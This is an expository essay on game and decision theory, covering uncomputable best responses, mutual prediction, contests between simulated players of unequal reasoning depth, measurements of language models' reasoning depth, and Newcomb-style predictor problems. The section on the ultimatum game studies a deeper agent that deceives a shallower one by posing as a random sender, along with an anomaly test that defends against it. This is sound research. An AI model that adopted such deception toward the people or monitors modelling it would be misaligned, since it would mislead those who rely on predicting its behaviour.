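The construction needs a way to punish wrong answers. Dargaj and Simonsen call a game trivial for a player if knowing the opponent's move always lets that player get their highest possible payoff. Rock-paper-scissors is trivial because every move loses to some other move. Against any computable strategy, the player can run the opponent's program to find its next move, then play the move that beats it.

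In any other two-player game, at least one of the opponent's moves limits the player to less than their maximum payoff. Dargaj and Simonsen proved that in such a game, if the player has at least two moves, some computable strategy has a best response but no computable best response. The prisoner's dilemma meets the condition, because a player can get 5 against a cooperator but at most 1 against a defector. Ordinary matching pennies does not, but the version in which matching on heads wins 3 and matching on tails wins 1 does, since the opponent can hold the matcher to 1 by showing only tails. The payoff table is enough to check whether a game meets the condition.

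The same games also allow computable strategies with no best response. Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma defects until the player first defects, in round *t*, and afterwards defects only once in every *t* + 1 rounds. A player who starts defecting in round 9 can average 4.6 from then on, and one who starts in round 99 can average 4.96. Starting later always raises this average, but a player who never defects gets 0 in every round.

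Dargaj and Simonsen also asked when a strategy that sets uncomputable tests can be part of an equilibrium. For this, the repeated game must also have an equilibrium in which the player gets more than the opponent's harshest punishment would leave them. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can get 3 a round by cooperating outside the tests, and the threat of getting only 1 a round keeps the player from giving wrong answers. The opponent loses nothing in the long run by setting the tests. The theorem covers only long-run averages and players who don't choose at random.

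### Players whose models include each other

When both players learn about each other as they play, each has to consider that the other is learning too. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this case in 1993. In their model, each player starts by assigning probabilities to a range of strategies the other might be using, then updates the probabilities after every round and plays a best response. If each player gave the other's real strategy a positive probability from the start, which Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, play approaches an equilibrium.

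Suppose each player believes the other will use a strategy from a certain set. It is hard to find a set that also contains each player's best response to those beliefs, but some small ones exist. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set contains every strategy that cooperates until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If you are unsure which of these your opponent is using, your best response is also one of them.

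Larger sets of strategies tend to leave out their own best responses. Suppose both players in matching pennies expect the other to use some program that takes at most a million steps per round. Predicting such an opponent may require running many of the programs it could be using, which takes far more than a million steps. A player who does this is using a strategy that the other has ruled out. The same problem arises with a limit of a billion steps, and with no limit the set includes strategies that have no computable best response. Wyeth and colleagues (2025) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that Kalai and Lehrer's work led to many impossibility results, including Nachbar's in 1997, and that progress towards a rich set that contains its own best responses was slow.

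*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gave the first solution to that problem. It used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced the year before. A program can query the oracle about whether another program's probability of printing 1 is above a given value, even if that other program queries the same oracle. If the probability equals the given value, the oracle may answer at random.

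Allowing the oracle to answer at random prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will itself print 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never print 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always print 1. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes half the time, so that the program prints 1 with probability one half. A player who always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts therefore chooses each option with probability one half, as in the equilibrium of matching pennies. The set of strategies that programs can carry out with the oracle's help contains the best responses to those strategies.

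No ordinary program can compute the oracle's answers, but some oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although it can never determine whether it has settled. Wyeth and colleagues describe limit-computable players. Each player picks a theory of the game and the other players at random, in proportion to how probable the theory currently seems, and acts on it. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response tends to 1 over time. The result shows that mutual prediction can be consistent, but nobody could use these strategies directly, because a real player has to move before knowing whether the guesses have settled.

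### Players of equal and unequal power

In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) asked whether two players find equilibrium more easily when their computing power is equal. Each player in their model commits in advance to a sequence of moves that repeats forever, and a player's computing power is the length of the repeating part. In the basic version, the repeating part must be as long as the player's computing power allows.

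Matching pennies has no equilibrium when both players use sequences of equal length. At least one player wins no more than half the rounds, and that player could win every round by switching to another sequence of the same length.

If the players repeat sequences of slightly different lengths, neither can tailor each move to the other's. Suppose that one player repeats heads, tails and wins when the coins match, while the other repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, each position in the first sequence meets each position in the second exactly once, so only the overall proportions of heads and tails matter, as if both players were choosing at random. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the first player averages 1/2 and could average 2/3 by always showing tails. With longer sequences, the players can come closer to equal proportions, and the gain from changing strategy shrinks toward zero.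 Li and Deng proved that two players whose growing power is nearly equal can approach an equilibrium in every two-player game if, from some point on, their power is never exactly equal. Otherwise, there are games in which they can't.

The equilibrium in matching pennies disappears again if players may use less than their full computing power, because one of them can always win at least another third of the rounds by changing strategy. If the player with the longer sequence wins less than two-thirds of the rounds, that player can switch to the other's length and win every round. If that player wins at least two-thirds, the other can reverse every coin and go from winning at most a third to winning at least two-thirds.

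Li and Deng apply the model to AI systems that trade with each other. They count an equilibrium as no trade and a failure to reach one as trade, since the players would keep changing their strategies. This uses "trade" loosely, because the players never agree to exchange anything. The instability also depends on barring players from choosing their sequences at random, which Ben-Porath's game allows. If both players filled in their sequences by coin toss and kept the results secret until play began, neither could gain on average by changing strategy, even if one had more computing power.

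## Contests between simulated players of unequal depth

To measure how much a player gains by reasoning one step further than its opponent, a programmer can build players that reason exactly one, two or three steps ahead and have them play each other thousands of times. Experiments with people can't settle this question, because an experimenter can't fix the number of steps a person takes. The theorems about automata don't settle it either, because they show only how large a machine must be to outguess another.

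### Predicting from the opponent's seat

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) built simulated players of unequal depth for rock-paper-scissors and three other games. A depth-0 player extrapolates from the opponent's past moves. A deeper player has no copy of the opponent's program, so it simulates the opponent by running its own decision process from the opponent's position and predicts the resulting move.

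Suppose both players have mostly played paper so far:

| Depth | Reasoning | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The opponent will play paper again | Scissors |
| 1 | The opponent expects paper from me and will play scissors | Rock |
| 2 | The opponent thinks I expect paper and will play scissors, so it will play rock | Paper |
| 3 | The opponent reasons as in the row above and will play paper | Scissors |

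A player doesn't know how deep its opponent is, so it has to learn which simulations to trust. For each depth above 0, it keeps a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 in its simulation at that depth. All confidences start at 0, so every player begins by extrapolating. When a simulation predicts the opponent's move correctly, *c* rises to λ + (1 − λ)*c*, where λ is the player's learning speed. When the prediction is wrong, *c* falls to (1 − λ)*c*. With a learning speed of 0.6, three correct predictions in a row raise the confidence from 0 to 0.6, 0.84 and then 0.94, and a wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.37. A player's confidence in a deeper simulation doesn't rise when a shallower one made the same correct prediction, so players are less likely to overestimate their opponents.

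The player then combines its predictions. Suppose past moves suggest that the opponent will play rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. A depth-0 player would play paper. A depth-1 player might predict from its simulation that the opponent will play paper, with a confidence of 0.9. It multiplies each original probability by 0.1 and adds 0.9 to the result for paper. This gives 0.05 for rock, 0.93 for paper and 0.02 for scissors, so it plays scissors.

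### The value of each extra step

De Weerd and colleagues had each player face an opponent one level shallower, at every combination of learning speeds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Each match of rock-paper-scissors lasted 20 rounds, and the published scores are averages over 500 matches.

They also used a longer game called limited bidding. Each player has five tokens, numbered 1 to 5. In each of five rounds, both players put down a token at the same time, and the higher number wins. Each token can be used only once, so opening with the 5 avoids losing the first round but leaves weaker tokens for the other four rounds.

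In limited bidding with only three tokens, the first round works like rock-paper-scissors. If both players choose at random afterwards, opening with 2 does better than opening with 1, 3 does better than 2, and 1 does better than 3. A player who opens with 3 against 1 wins that round but then loses the remaining two by an average of 1.5 rounds.

| Contest | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited bidding with five tokens |
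|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 against depth 0 | Depth 1 leads if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Depth 1 leads if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| Depth 2 against depth 1 | Depth 2 has a clear but slightly smaller lead | Depth 2 leads if its learning speed is above 0.12 |
| Depth 3 against depth 2 | Depth 3 usually has a small lead but can lose to a slow learner | Depth 3 barely leads |
| Depth 4 against depth 3 | The faster learner leads | Neither has an advantage |

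A depth-1 player wins almost every round of rock-paper-scissors when both players learn fast. Slow learners are harder to exploit because their probabilities can drift towards being equal. Tiny differences then decide the next move, so a slightly inaccurate simulation predicts the wrong one. Players also assume that the opponent learns at their own speed. A wrong assumption does little harm in rock-paper-scissors, but in limited bidding players do best when the assumption is correct.

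*Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, an earlier version by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, made players less predictable by having them choose each move with a probability proportional to its chance of winning, instead of always choosing the best one. A depth-1 player still averaged up to 0.9 points per round against depth 0, while a depth-3 player never averaged as much as 0.3 against depth 2. The drop after the second step therefore doesn't depend on players always making the move that looks best.

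Deeper players also store more information, so their lead might come from memory alone. De Weerd and Verheij, in *The Advantage of Higher-Order Theory of Mind*, concluded from additional tests that extra memory could not fully explain the lead in limited bidding. In rock-paper-scissors, however, de Weerd and colleagues found that a player seemed to gain more from using memory to record the opponent's past moves than to model the opponent's reasoning.

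### Why the third step adds so little

One possible reason is that rock-paper-scissors has only three moves. In the first table, depth 3 leads to the same move as depth 0, so a player can't easily tell a very deep opponent from a very shallow one. To test this, de Weerd and colleagues used a version with five moves, in which each move loses to exactly one other. The extra moves helped depth-3 players recognise an opponent that never learned. But depth-3 players still had only a small lead over depth-2 players, so the number of moves is not the main reason.

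De Weerd and colleagues instead attribute the small lead to the shallower player's confusion. When a depth-3 player meets a depth-2 player, both start by extrapolating. Their depth-1 simulations predict this correctly, so both begin to play as depth-1 players. Their depth-2 simulations then become accurate, and both begin to play as depth-2 players. The depth-2 player now has no simulation that fits its opponent, so all its predictions fail. It loses confidence in them and goes back to extrapolating.

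The depth-3 player can exploit this by playing as a depth-1 player, but a depth-2 player can recognise depth-1 play and respond to it. The depth-2 player therefore keeps changing its behaviour, and the depth-3 player has to keep relearning it. A depth-1 player that falls back to extrapolating cannot do this, because recognising depth-1 play takes two steps. This would explain why the second step helps much more than the third.

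Greater depth also helps less when several moves are equally good. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, each of the five moves beats two others. An opponent that expects paper can play either scissors or lizard, so a correct simulation of its reasoning may still not reveal its move. In the earlier version of the experiment, a depth-1 player's best average score against a depth-0 player fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in this game.

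De Weerd and colleagues tested their players only against others of the same design, so the results show the value of depth only among players that try to predict each other. A deep player might not beat a well-designed program that works differently, such as the machines that search for repeated sequences in matching pennies.

### Whether depth wins over generations

If more successful types leave more copies of themselves, a type's spread depends on how well it does against everyone it meets, including others of its own type. So deep players may not take over a population even if they win their matches against shallower players.

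In 1993, the economist Dale Stahl argued that being right is just as good as being smart. Selection favors players with higher payoffs, regardless of how they chose their moves. The game from Alaoui and Penta's experiment can illustrate this. Each player asks for 11 to 20 tokens and receives that amount, plus 10 tokens if both ask for the same number, or a larger bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. If everyone asks for 20, each player gets 30 tokens. Types that reason one step further than the rest then earn more and spread, until everyone asks for 11 and gets 21.

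At that point, a player who reasons through nine steps to reach 11 earns exactly as much as one who always asks for 11 out of habit. If reasoning takes any effort, the player with the habit does better. De Weerd and colleagues similarly argue that in games with an equilibrium in definite moves, a player who models others is unlikely to outperform one who simply plays the equilibrium move. But the habit is useful only as long as the game stays the same. If the lowest permitted request fell to 5, players who could reason would have an advantage again.

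In 2012 the economist Erik Mohlin studied populations in which level-*k* players of different depths compete, and found that shallow types can survive alongside deeper ones under plausible conditions. For example, in a population playing rock-paper-scissors, level-0 players might always play rock, level-1 players paper and level-2 players scissors. If everyone is level 2, they all tie, and a level-0 newcomer beats them all. As level 0 spreads, level 1 gains the advantage, and then level 2 does. No type can take over for good, because each does well only when the type it beats is common enough.

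The two examples differ because the token game has a move that is the best choice when everyone else makes it too, and rock-paper-scissors doesn't. In the token game, the deeper types drive out the shallower ones but leave everyone with 21 tokens instead of 30. In rock-paper-scissors, the shallowest type beats the deepest one in the population.

### A shallow player's defence

A shallow player can model other players only to a limited depth, so a deeper opponent can work out what it will believe and feed it misleading evidence. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, studied a defence in which the shallow player stops relying on its models once it notices that none of them fits. It can do this without understanding the opponent.

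The main example is a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender divides one unit of money in steps of 0.1, and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing.

The shallow receiver can model three simple senders. One makes random offers. The other two bargain, starting with offers near 0 and raising them after a rejection, but one insists on keeping at least 0.1 of each unit and the other at least 0.5. The receiver does best by rejecting a bargaining sender's low offers until they improve. Rejecting a random sender's offers does not lead to better ones, so the receiver should accept every offer.

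A deeper sender can simulate this receiver and exploit it by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargaining sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. Even five offers of 0.1 in a row would not change the receiver's conclusion, because a random sender is exactly as likely to make those five offers as any other five. In the simulations, the deceptive sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected, depending on the minimum the sender insisted on.

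### The anomaly test

Alon and colleagues gave the receiver a test to run after every round. For each kind of sender it can model, the receiver does the following:

1. It simulates 200 series of offers from that kind of sender and compresses each one with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. Repetitive series shrink more than varied ones. If the real series shrinks unusually much or unusually little compared with the simulated ones, the receiver rules out that kind of sender.
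2. It simulates the total it would have earned from that kind of sender so far. If its real total is unusually high or low, it also rules out that kind of sender.
3. Once it has ruled out every kind of sender, it rejects all offers for the rest of the game.

The last step is a grim trigger, which means punishing the other player forever after a single offence. It is a disposition because the receiver no longer tries to predict the sender.

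The test's strictness depends on two numbers, δ for the compression check and ω for the earnings check. If ω is 0.1, the receiver's total must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated totals. A receiver that accepts every offer from a random sender earns 6 units on average over 12 rounds, and the middle 80 percent of totals run from about 4.6 to 7.4. A sender that offers 0.1 every time would give the receiver only 1.2 units, far too few to pass. If ω is 0.3, the permitted range narrows to about 5.4 to 6.6.

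The defence works partly because the deeper sender can predict it. The sender simulates the receiver's reasoning, including the test, and sees that low offers will end the game, so it has a reason to offer more. The receiver's rule therefore acts as a commitment, even though carrying it out would cost the receiver money too.

### More equal is not always richer

The deceptive sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and give away more to be more convincing, until it could no longer pass the test at a profit. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent.

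However, the test didn't always raise the receiver's earnings. Without it, the receiver averaged about 0.1 per round against a deceptive sender. Against a sender that insisted on keeping only 0.1, the best settings roughly doubled this, but some others cut it by more than half. Against a sender that insisted on keeping 0.5, the receiver earned more than 0.1 only when both δ and ω were 0.1. At stricter settings, this sender had so little to gain from passing the test that it soon set off the punishment, which left both players with little but hurt the sender more.

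False alarms were also a problem. Even with both numbers at 0.1, the receiver wrongly rejected a random sender in nearly half of the games, and at the strictest settings it did so almost every time. This follows from the test's design. In each round, about one in five honest totals falls outside the permitted range when ω is 0.1, and about three in five do when ω is 0.3. The compression check adds further mistakes. The receiver repeats both checks every round and never reconsiders a sender it has ruled out, so the chance of a false alarm grows with each round.

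At the loosest settings, false alarms cut the receiver's average earnings from a random sender from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. The test gained the receiver at most about 0.1 per round against a deceptive sender, so it would be worth using only if deceptive senders were at least as common as random ones. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the test is too aggressive and suggest replacing its yes-or-no verdict with a probability. A graded response might also do less harm than permanent punishment, which an innocent mistake can trigger.

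### A zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the shallow player can protect itself without giving up money to punish its opponent. Alon and colleagues used a game with two possible payoff tables. The numbers below are what the row player wins from the column player:

| Row player's move | Game 1: left | Game 1: middle | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: middle | Game 2: right |
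|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The same table applies in all 12 rounds. The column player doesn't know which table it is and has to infer it from the row player's moves, since neither player sees any payoffs until the end.

Suppose they are playing game 1 and the row player knows it. A simple row player that treats the three columns as equally likely plays top, which wins 2 on average, while bottom wins two-thirds. A column player that can model this reasoning sees top, infers game 1, and plays middle to avoid losing anything. A deeper row player therefore opens with bottom, as if they were playing game 2. This fools the column player into playing left and losing 4. In the simulations, this trick put the row player about 7 points ahead on average.

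An even deeper column player recognises bottom as a bluff, infers that they are playing game 1, and plays right for a payoff of 2. The row player can't model such an opponent, so it dismisses the unexpected move as noise and keeps losing.

With the anomaly test, the row player notices that no column player it can model would behave this way. It can't check its earnings, so it uses how often the column player makes each move. It then switches to the minimax policy, choosing the move whose worst result is best. In game 1, the worst result is 0 for top and −2 for bottom, so it plays top. The column player's best response is middle, and both get 0 in each round.

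Here, the shallow player does better with the fixed policy than by continuing to model an opponent it can't understand. After a false alarm, it would miss the chance to win 4 from a gullible opponent, but playing top in game 1 could never make it lose. In the ultimatum game, a false alarm makes the receiver lose everything it could have earned from an honest sender.

Both sets of results assume that the shallow player's models are correct for every opponent within its depth. A player with slightly wrong models would raise more false alarms. A deceiver that imitated a simple type perfectly would never set off the test, but it would gain little by doing so. An unexpectedly generous opponent can also be flagged, because the test's earnings check has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

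### The depth of language models

Programmers choose the depth of the simulated players, but the depth of a language model has to be measured. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro in four games designed so that different depths lead to different moves. In one game, the moves from level 0 to level 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model can't get them all right by subtracting 3 each time. When given a description of the opponent's depth, the models generally reasoned the right number of steps, even when the task called for ten. Their errors came from taking the wrong number of steps, while their best responses to the moves they expected were usually correct. When the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves,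 accuracy fell sharply, and by different amounts in different games. A model that can carry out ten steps may therefore fail to work out how many it needs, and the depth it shows varies widely with the game and with what it knows about its opponent.

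## Newcomb's problem with a predictor weaker than the chooser

In the contests between simulated players, an extra step of reasoning sometimes gained a player very little but rarely did much harm. In April 2010, however, the computer scientist Gary Drescher described a variant of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power costs a player nearly a million dollars. The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

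### One box or two

A chooser faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take box B alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in box B if it expected the chooser to take only that box, or left box B empty if it expected the chooser to take both. The chooser knows all this and knows that the predictor is usually right.

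| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take box B only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Newcomb's problem doesn't need a superintelligent predictor, though the version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory, uses one from another galaxy. If the predictor is right with probability *R*, people who take one box get *R* × $1,000,000 on average, and people who take both get $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000. When *R* is 0.99, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. One-boxers do better on average whenever *R* is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

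The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, and whatever box B contains, the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than box B alone. Drescher imagined a friend who can see into box B and wants the chooser to be as rich as possible. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether box B held a million dollars or nothing.

Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box because it rates an option by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the chooser takes it, while causal decision theory recommends taking both because it counts only what the choice causes. But even a causal reasoner would want to be a one-boxer before the predictor starts work. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls one-boxing the best policy *ex ante* (in advance).

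The same paper examines how causal decision theory could recommend taking one box. If the predictor works by simulation, the chooser may not be able to tell whether they are the real person or the predictor's copy. The copy's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more if the chooser is the copy and $1,000 less if not. If the two are equally likely, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more on average, and it breaks even when the chance of being the copy is about one in a thousand. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) replies that the copy will presumably stop existing soon after it decides. A chooser who cares only about their own fate should therefore assume that they are the real person, because otherwise the choice makes no difference to them.

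This argument for taking one box works only if the predictor runs a copy of the chooser. A predictor that reasons about the chooser abstractly creates no copy, so the chooser can be sure that it is not one.

### Choosing a policy

Updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends taking one box without appealing to copies. In this theory, a policy is a rule that gives an act for everything the chooser might learn. The chooser works out which policy would have been best to have before it learned anything, and does what that policy prescribes, instead of asking which act is best now. *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes such choosers as behaving the way a causal reasoner would wish it had committed itself to behave.

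Updateless decision theory differs most from its rivals when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts $1 million in box B if it expects the chooser to see the money and take only that box. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking both boxes after seeing the million. An updateless chooser leaves the $1,000 behind, because if its policy were to take both boxes, it would probably have found box B empty.

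The updateless chooser can still take both boxes if box B is empty, since the predictor considers only what the chooser would do on seeing the million. With a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, this policy earns $990,010 on average, $10 more than one-boxing earns when box B is opaque. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) found the same small advantage for functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares and which is closely related to updateless theory.

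### A chooser that can run the predictor

Drescher's variant, "agent simulates predictor", uses the opaque box again but gives the chooser much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor knows that the chooser decides by updateless decision theory, but is far too slow to run that method step by step. The chooser knows the predictor's program and can run it easily. Drescher distilled the problem from similar versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Dai and others had been discussing.

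The chooser runs the predictor's program and learns what it predicted. The program's output is a fact of arithmetic, so the chooser now gives it probability 1 whichever option it considers. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if box B is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so the chooser takes both.

The predictor can foresee the result of the chooser's calculation without running it, as long as it knows that the chooser can work out the prediction and will treat it as settled. It therefore predicts that the chooser will take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty and the chooser gets $1,000. A chooser with the same method but a slower computer would not have learned the prediction, so it could have kept treating the prediction as dependent on its own policy and earned $1 million.

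The updateless theory succeeds with transparent boxes but fails here, even though running the predictor is like looking into the box. This is because a chooser following the theory sets aside what it has observed but keeps what it has calculated. If it sees a million dollars in the box, that is an observation, and it can ask what it would have seen under another policy. But the predictor's output is a mathematical consequence of its known code, so the chooser treats that output as the same under every policy.

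A causal reasoner loses nothing by having a faster computer, because it would have taken both boxes anyway. Drescher's variant is therefore mainly a problem for theories designed to earn the million.

The events in the story are consistent, although some readers have objected that the story contradicts itself because the predictor foresees the chooser's decision while the chooser treats the prediction as independent of that decision. The predictor expects the chooser to take both boxes, the chooser takes both, and the prediction is correct. However, the chooser may be wrong to believe that it would have faced the same prediction if it had been a different sort of chooser.

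The predictor needs only a short general argument to predict Drescher's chooser because the chooser, unlike Scriven's avoider, doesn't want to surprise anyone. The chooser would be better off if the predictor could expect it to take one box.

### Two searches for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, formalized the problem in 2011 as a program that calls the chooser's and predictor's programs and returns a sum of money. Like FairBot, those two programs search for proofs about each other instead of running each other.

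A later model built on Slepnev's uses two axiom systems, Peano arithmetic and set theory. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Set theory is stronger because it can prove everything Peano arithmetic can, and also that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

The chooser goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. For each one, it searches for a proof that some act leads to that payoff, and performs that act as soon as it finds a proof. If it finds none, it takes both boxes. The predictor searches for a proof that the chooser will take one box or a proof that it will take both. It fills box B if it finds the first, and otherwise leaves it empty.

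Suppose first that the chooser uses set theory but checks only proofs up to some large length *N*, while the predictor uses Peano arithmetic and has no limit. The chooser's reasoning runs as follows:

1. The chooser's own program stops within a known number of steps, so Peano arithmetic can prove what it does by writing out the whole run. If the chooser takes one box, the predictor can find a proof of that.
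2. Whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. If the predictor finds a proof that the chooser takes one box, the chooser does take one box.
3. Box B is therefore full exactly when the chooser takes one box.

All of this has a short proof in set theory, so the chooser finds the proof without working out the prediction. It finds no proof that any act pays $1,001,000. If it did, it would perform that act and receive less, and set theory would have proved something false. It finds a proof that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The predictor proves in Peano arithmetic that the chooser takes one box, and fills the box.

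With the roles swapped, the predictor uses set theory with proofs up to length *N*, and the chooser uses Peano arithmetic without a limit. The predictor's program now stops within a known number of steps, so the chooser can prove what the predictor does by writing out its run. If box B is full, the chooser proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and takes both. If box B is empty, the best payoff it can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it still takes both. Set theory has a short proof of this whole argument, including that the chooser won't find a false proof in Peano arithmetic. The predictor finds this short proof and leaves box B empty.

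| Chooser | Predictor | Boxes taken | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger axioms, limited search | Weaker axioms, unlimited search | One | $1,000,000 |
| Weaker axioms, unlimited search | Stronger axioms, limited search | Both | $1,000 |

Strong axioms allow one party to trust the other's reasoning without repeating it, which is a separate advantage from having the computing power to find out the other's answer. The chooser that gets the million can prove that the predictor is reliable but can't check what it predicted, while the chooser that gets $1,000 can check the prediction but can't prove that the predictor is reliable.

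The table changes the axioms and the search limit together, so it doesn't show which of them matters. In a small extension, the chooser uses set theory with an unlimited search, and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic with a limited one. If box B were full, the predictor would have proved that the chooser takes one box. But the chooser would then have verified that the box was full and taken both, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. Box B must therefore be empty, and the unlimited search leaves the chooser with $1,000 despite its stronger axioms.

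*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* explicitly idealises the search as unlimited by using an axiom system that acts like a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program ever stops. The results are the same as in the model with length limits.

Stronger axioms don't guarantee that a predictor will succeed either. One can strengthen Peano arithmetic by adding the axiom that it is consistent, then the axiom that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a predictor with a hundred such additions, facing an updateless chooser that searches for proofs in plain Peano arithmetic. In some situations, this predictor doesn't predict the choice correctly.

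Peano arithmetic can't prove that set theory is consistent, so the chooser that takes both boxes has no proof that the predictor's reasoning can be trusted. One could argue that it is right to ignore that reasoning. The formal model therefore differs slightly from Drescher's problem, in which the chooser knows that the predictor is reliable. It is still worrying that the chooser in the model proves it would get nothing by taking one box, when a chooser that reliably took one box would have found a million there.

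### Deciding early

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these discussions, suggested to Slepnev that the chooser could avoid this problem by deciding quickly. It would use only a small part of its computing power and not simulate the predictor, so that the predictor could follow the chooser's reasoning to the end.

Suppose that the predictor can carry out 1,000 steps and the chooser a million, and that the predictor leaves box B empty when it can't reach a conclusion.

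| What the chooser does | What the predictor concludes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Settles on one box after 200 steps and stops | One box, by copying all 200 steps | $1,000,000 |
| Settles on one box after 200 steps, then simulates the predictor and reconsiders | Both boxes, by the general argument | $1,000 |
| Settles on one box after 500,000 steps that have no shortcut | Nothing | $0 |
| Simulates the predictor and takes whatever then pays most | Both boxes, by the general argument | $1,000 |

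The chooser that reaches the right decision too slowly does worst, because it takes only one box but the predictor can't tell in advance that it will. The chooser that decides early and then reconsiders does no better than one that never tried to decide early. An early decision therefore has to be a commitment, and the predictor must be able to tell that the chooser won't use its remaining 999,800 steps to change its mind.

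Slepnev thought the idea promising but didn't know how to state it as a general method, because a chooser needs a reason to stop thinking early, and finding that reason also takes thought. A chooser might prove that relying on any proof longer than *N* leads to a payoff of only $1,000. But Slepnev's formal chooser can't act on this discovery, because its program makes it use whatever it has proved, including a long proof that would be harmless if left unused.

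A chooser could instead learn from experience why it should decide early. It might meet the same kind of predictor many times, and the predictor might succeed whenever the chooser avoids calculations that take too much computing power to copy. The chooser could then learn that one-boxing after a little computation tends to pay a million. It could also practise on small invented problems and notice that deciding early works well in them. A chooser that faces a single predictor may notice this only after the predictor has stopped following its reasoning, and by then the chooser can do no better than take both boxes.

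In another proposal, the chooser looks for a proof that the prediction always equals its decision. It then evaluates each option by changing both together, even if it already knows the prediction. Slepnev pointed out that the result depends on which proof the chooser finds first. If it first proves that its payoff is $1,000, with no mention of its decision, it has no reason to prefer one box. It may then take both, which makes the statement true.

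### Choosing a policy before simulating

A chooser doesn't have to avoid simulating the predictor if it has already decided how to respond to the result. With an opaque box and an accurate predictor, it has four policies to choose from:

| Policy | Predictions that would come true | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the simulation shows | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both whatever the simulation shows | Both boxes | $1,000 |
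| Take one box if box B is full, both if it is empty | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Take both if box B is full, one box if it is empty | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The last policy is Scriven's avoider again, and no predictor can be right about it. The third is risky because both predictions would be accurate, so the predictor can settle what the chooser does by picking one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns about this form of control, in which a powerful predictor selects among self-fulfilling predictions. Taking one box regardless of the prediction is the only policy that secures the million, but if the predictor makes a mistake, the chooser knowingly takes an empty box.

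In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski worked out how a program could make this choice. The program uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The inductor works like a betting market, in which prices settle as traders learn which statements are true. The program first runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and acts on the refined probabilities as the policy prescribes.

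At the early stage, the inductor hasn't computed what the predictor will do, but it may already assign a high probability to the prediction being correct. If so, its expected payoff is $1 million for a policy of one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. A short proof search would do worse because it can't act on the predictor's reliability without proving it, whereas the inductor only has to assign it a high probability.

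Choosing a policy is also more flexible than ignoring the prediction. As Demski remarks, information doesn't divide neatly into facts to ignore and facts to use. A policy can include a different response to each fact. For example, the chooser's policy could be to one-box whatever prediction the simulation shows, but to leave the room if the simulation shows that the boxes are on fire.

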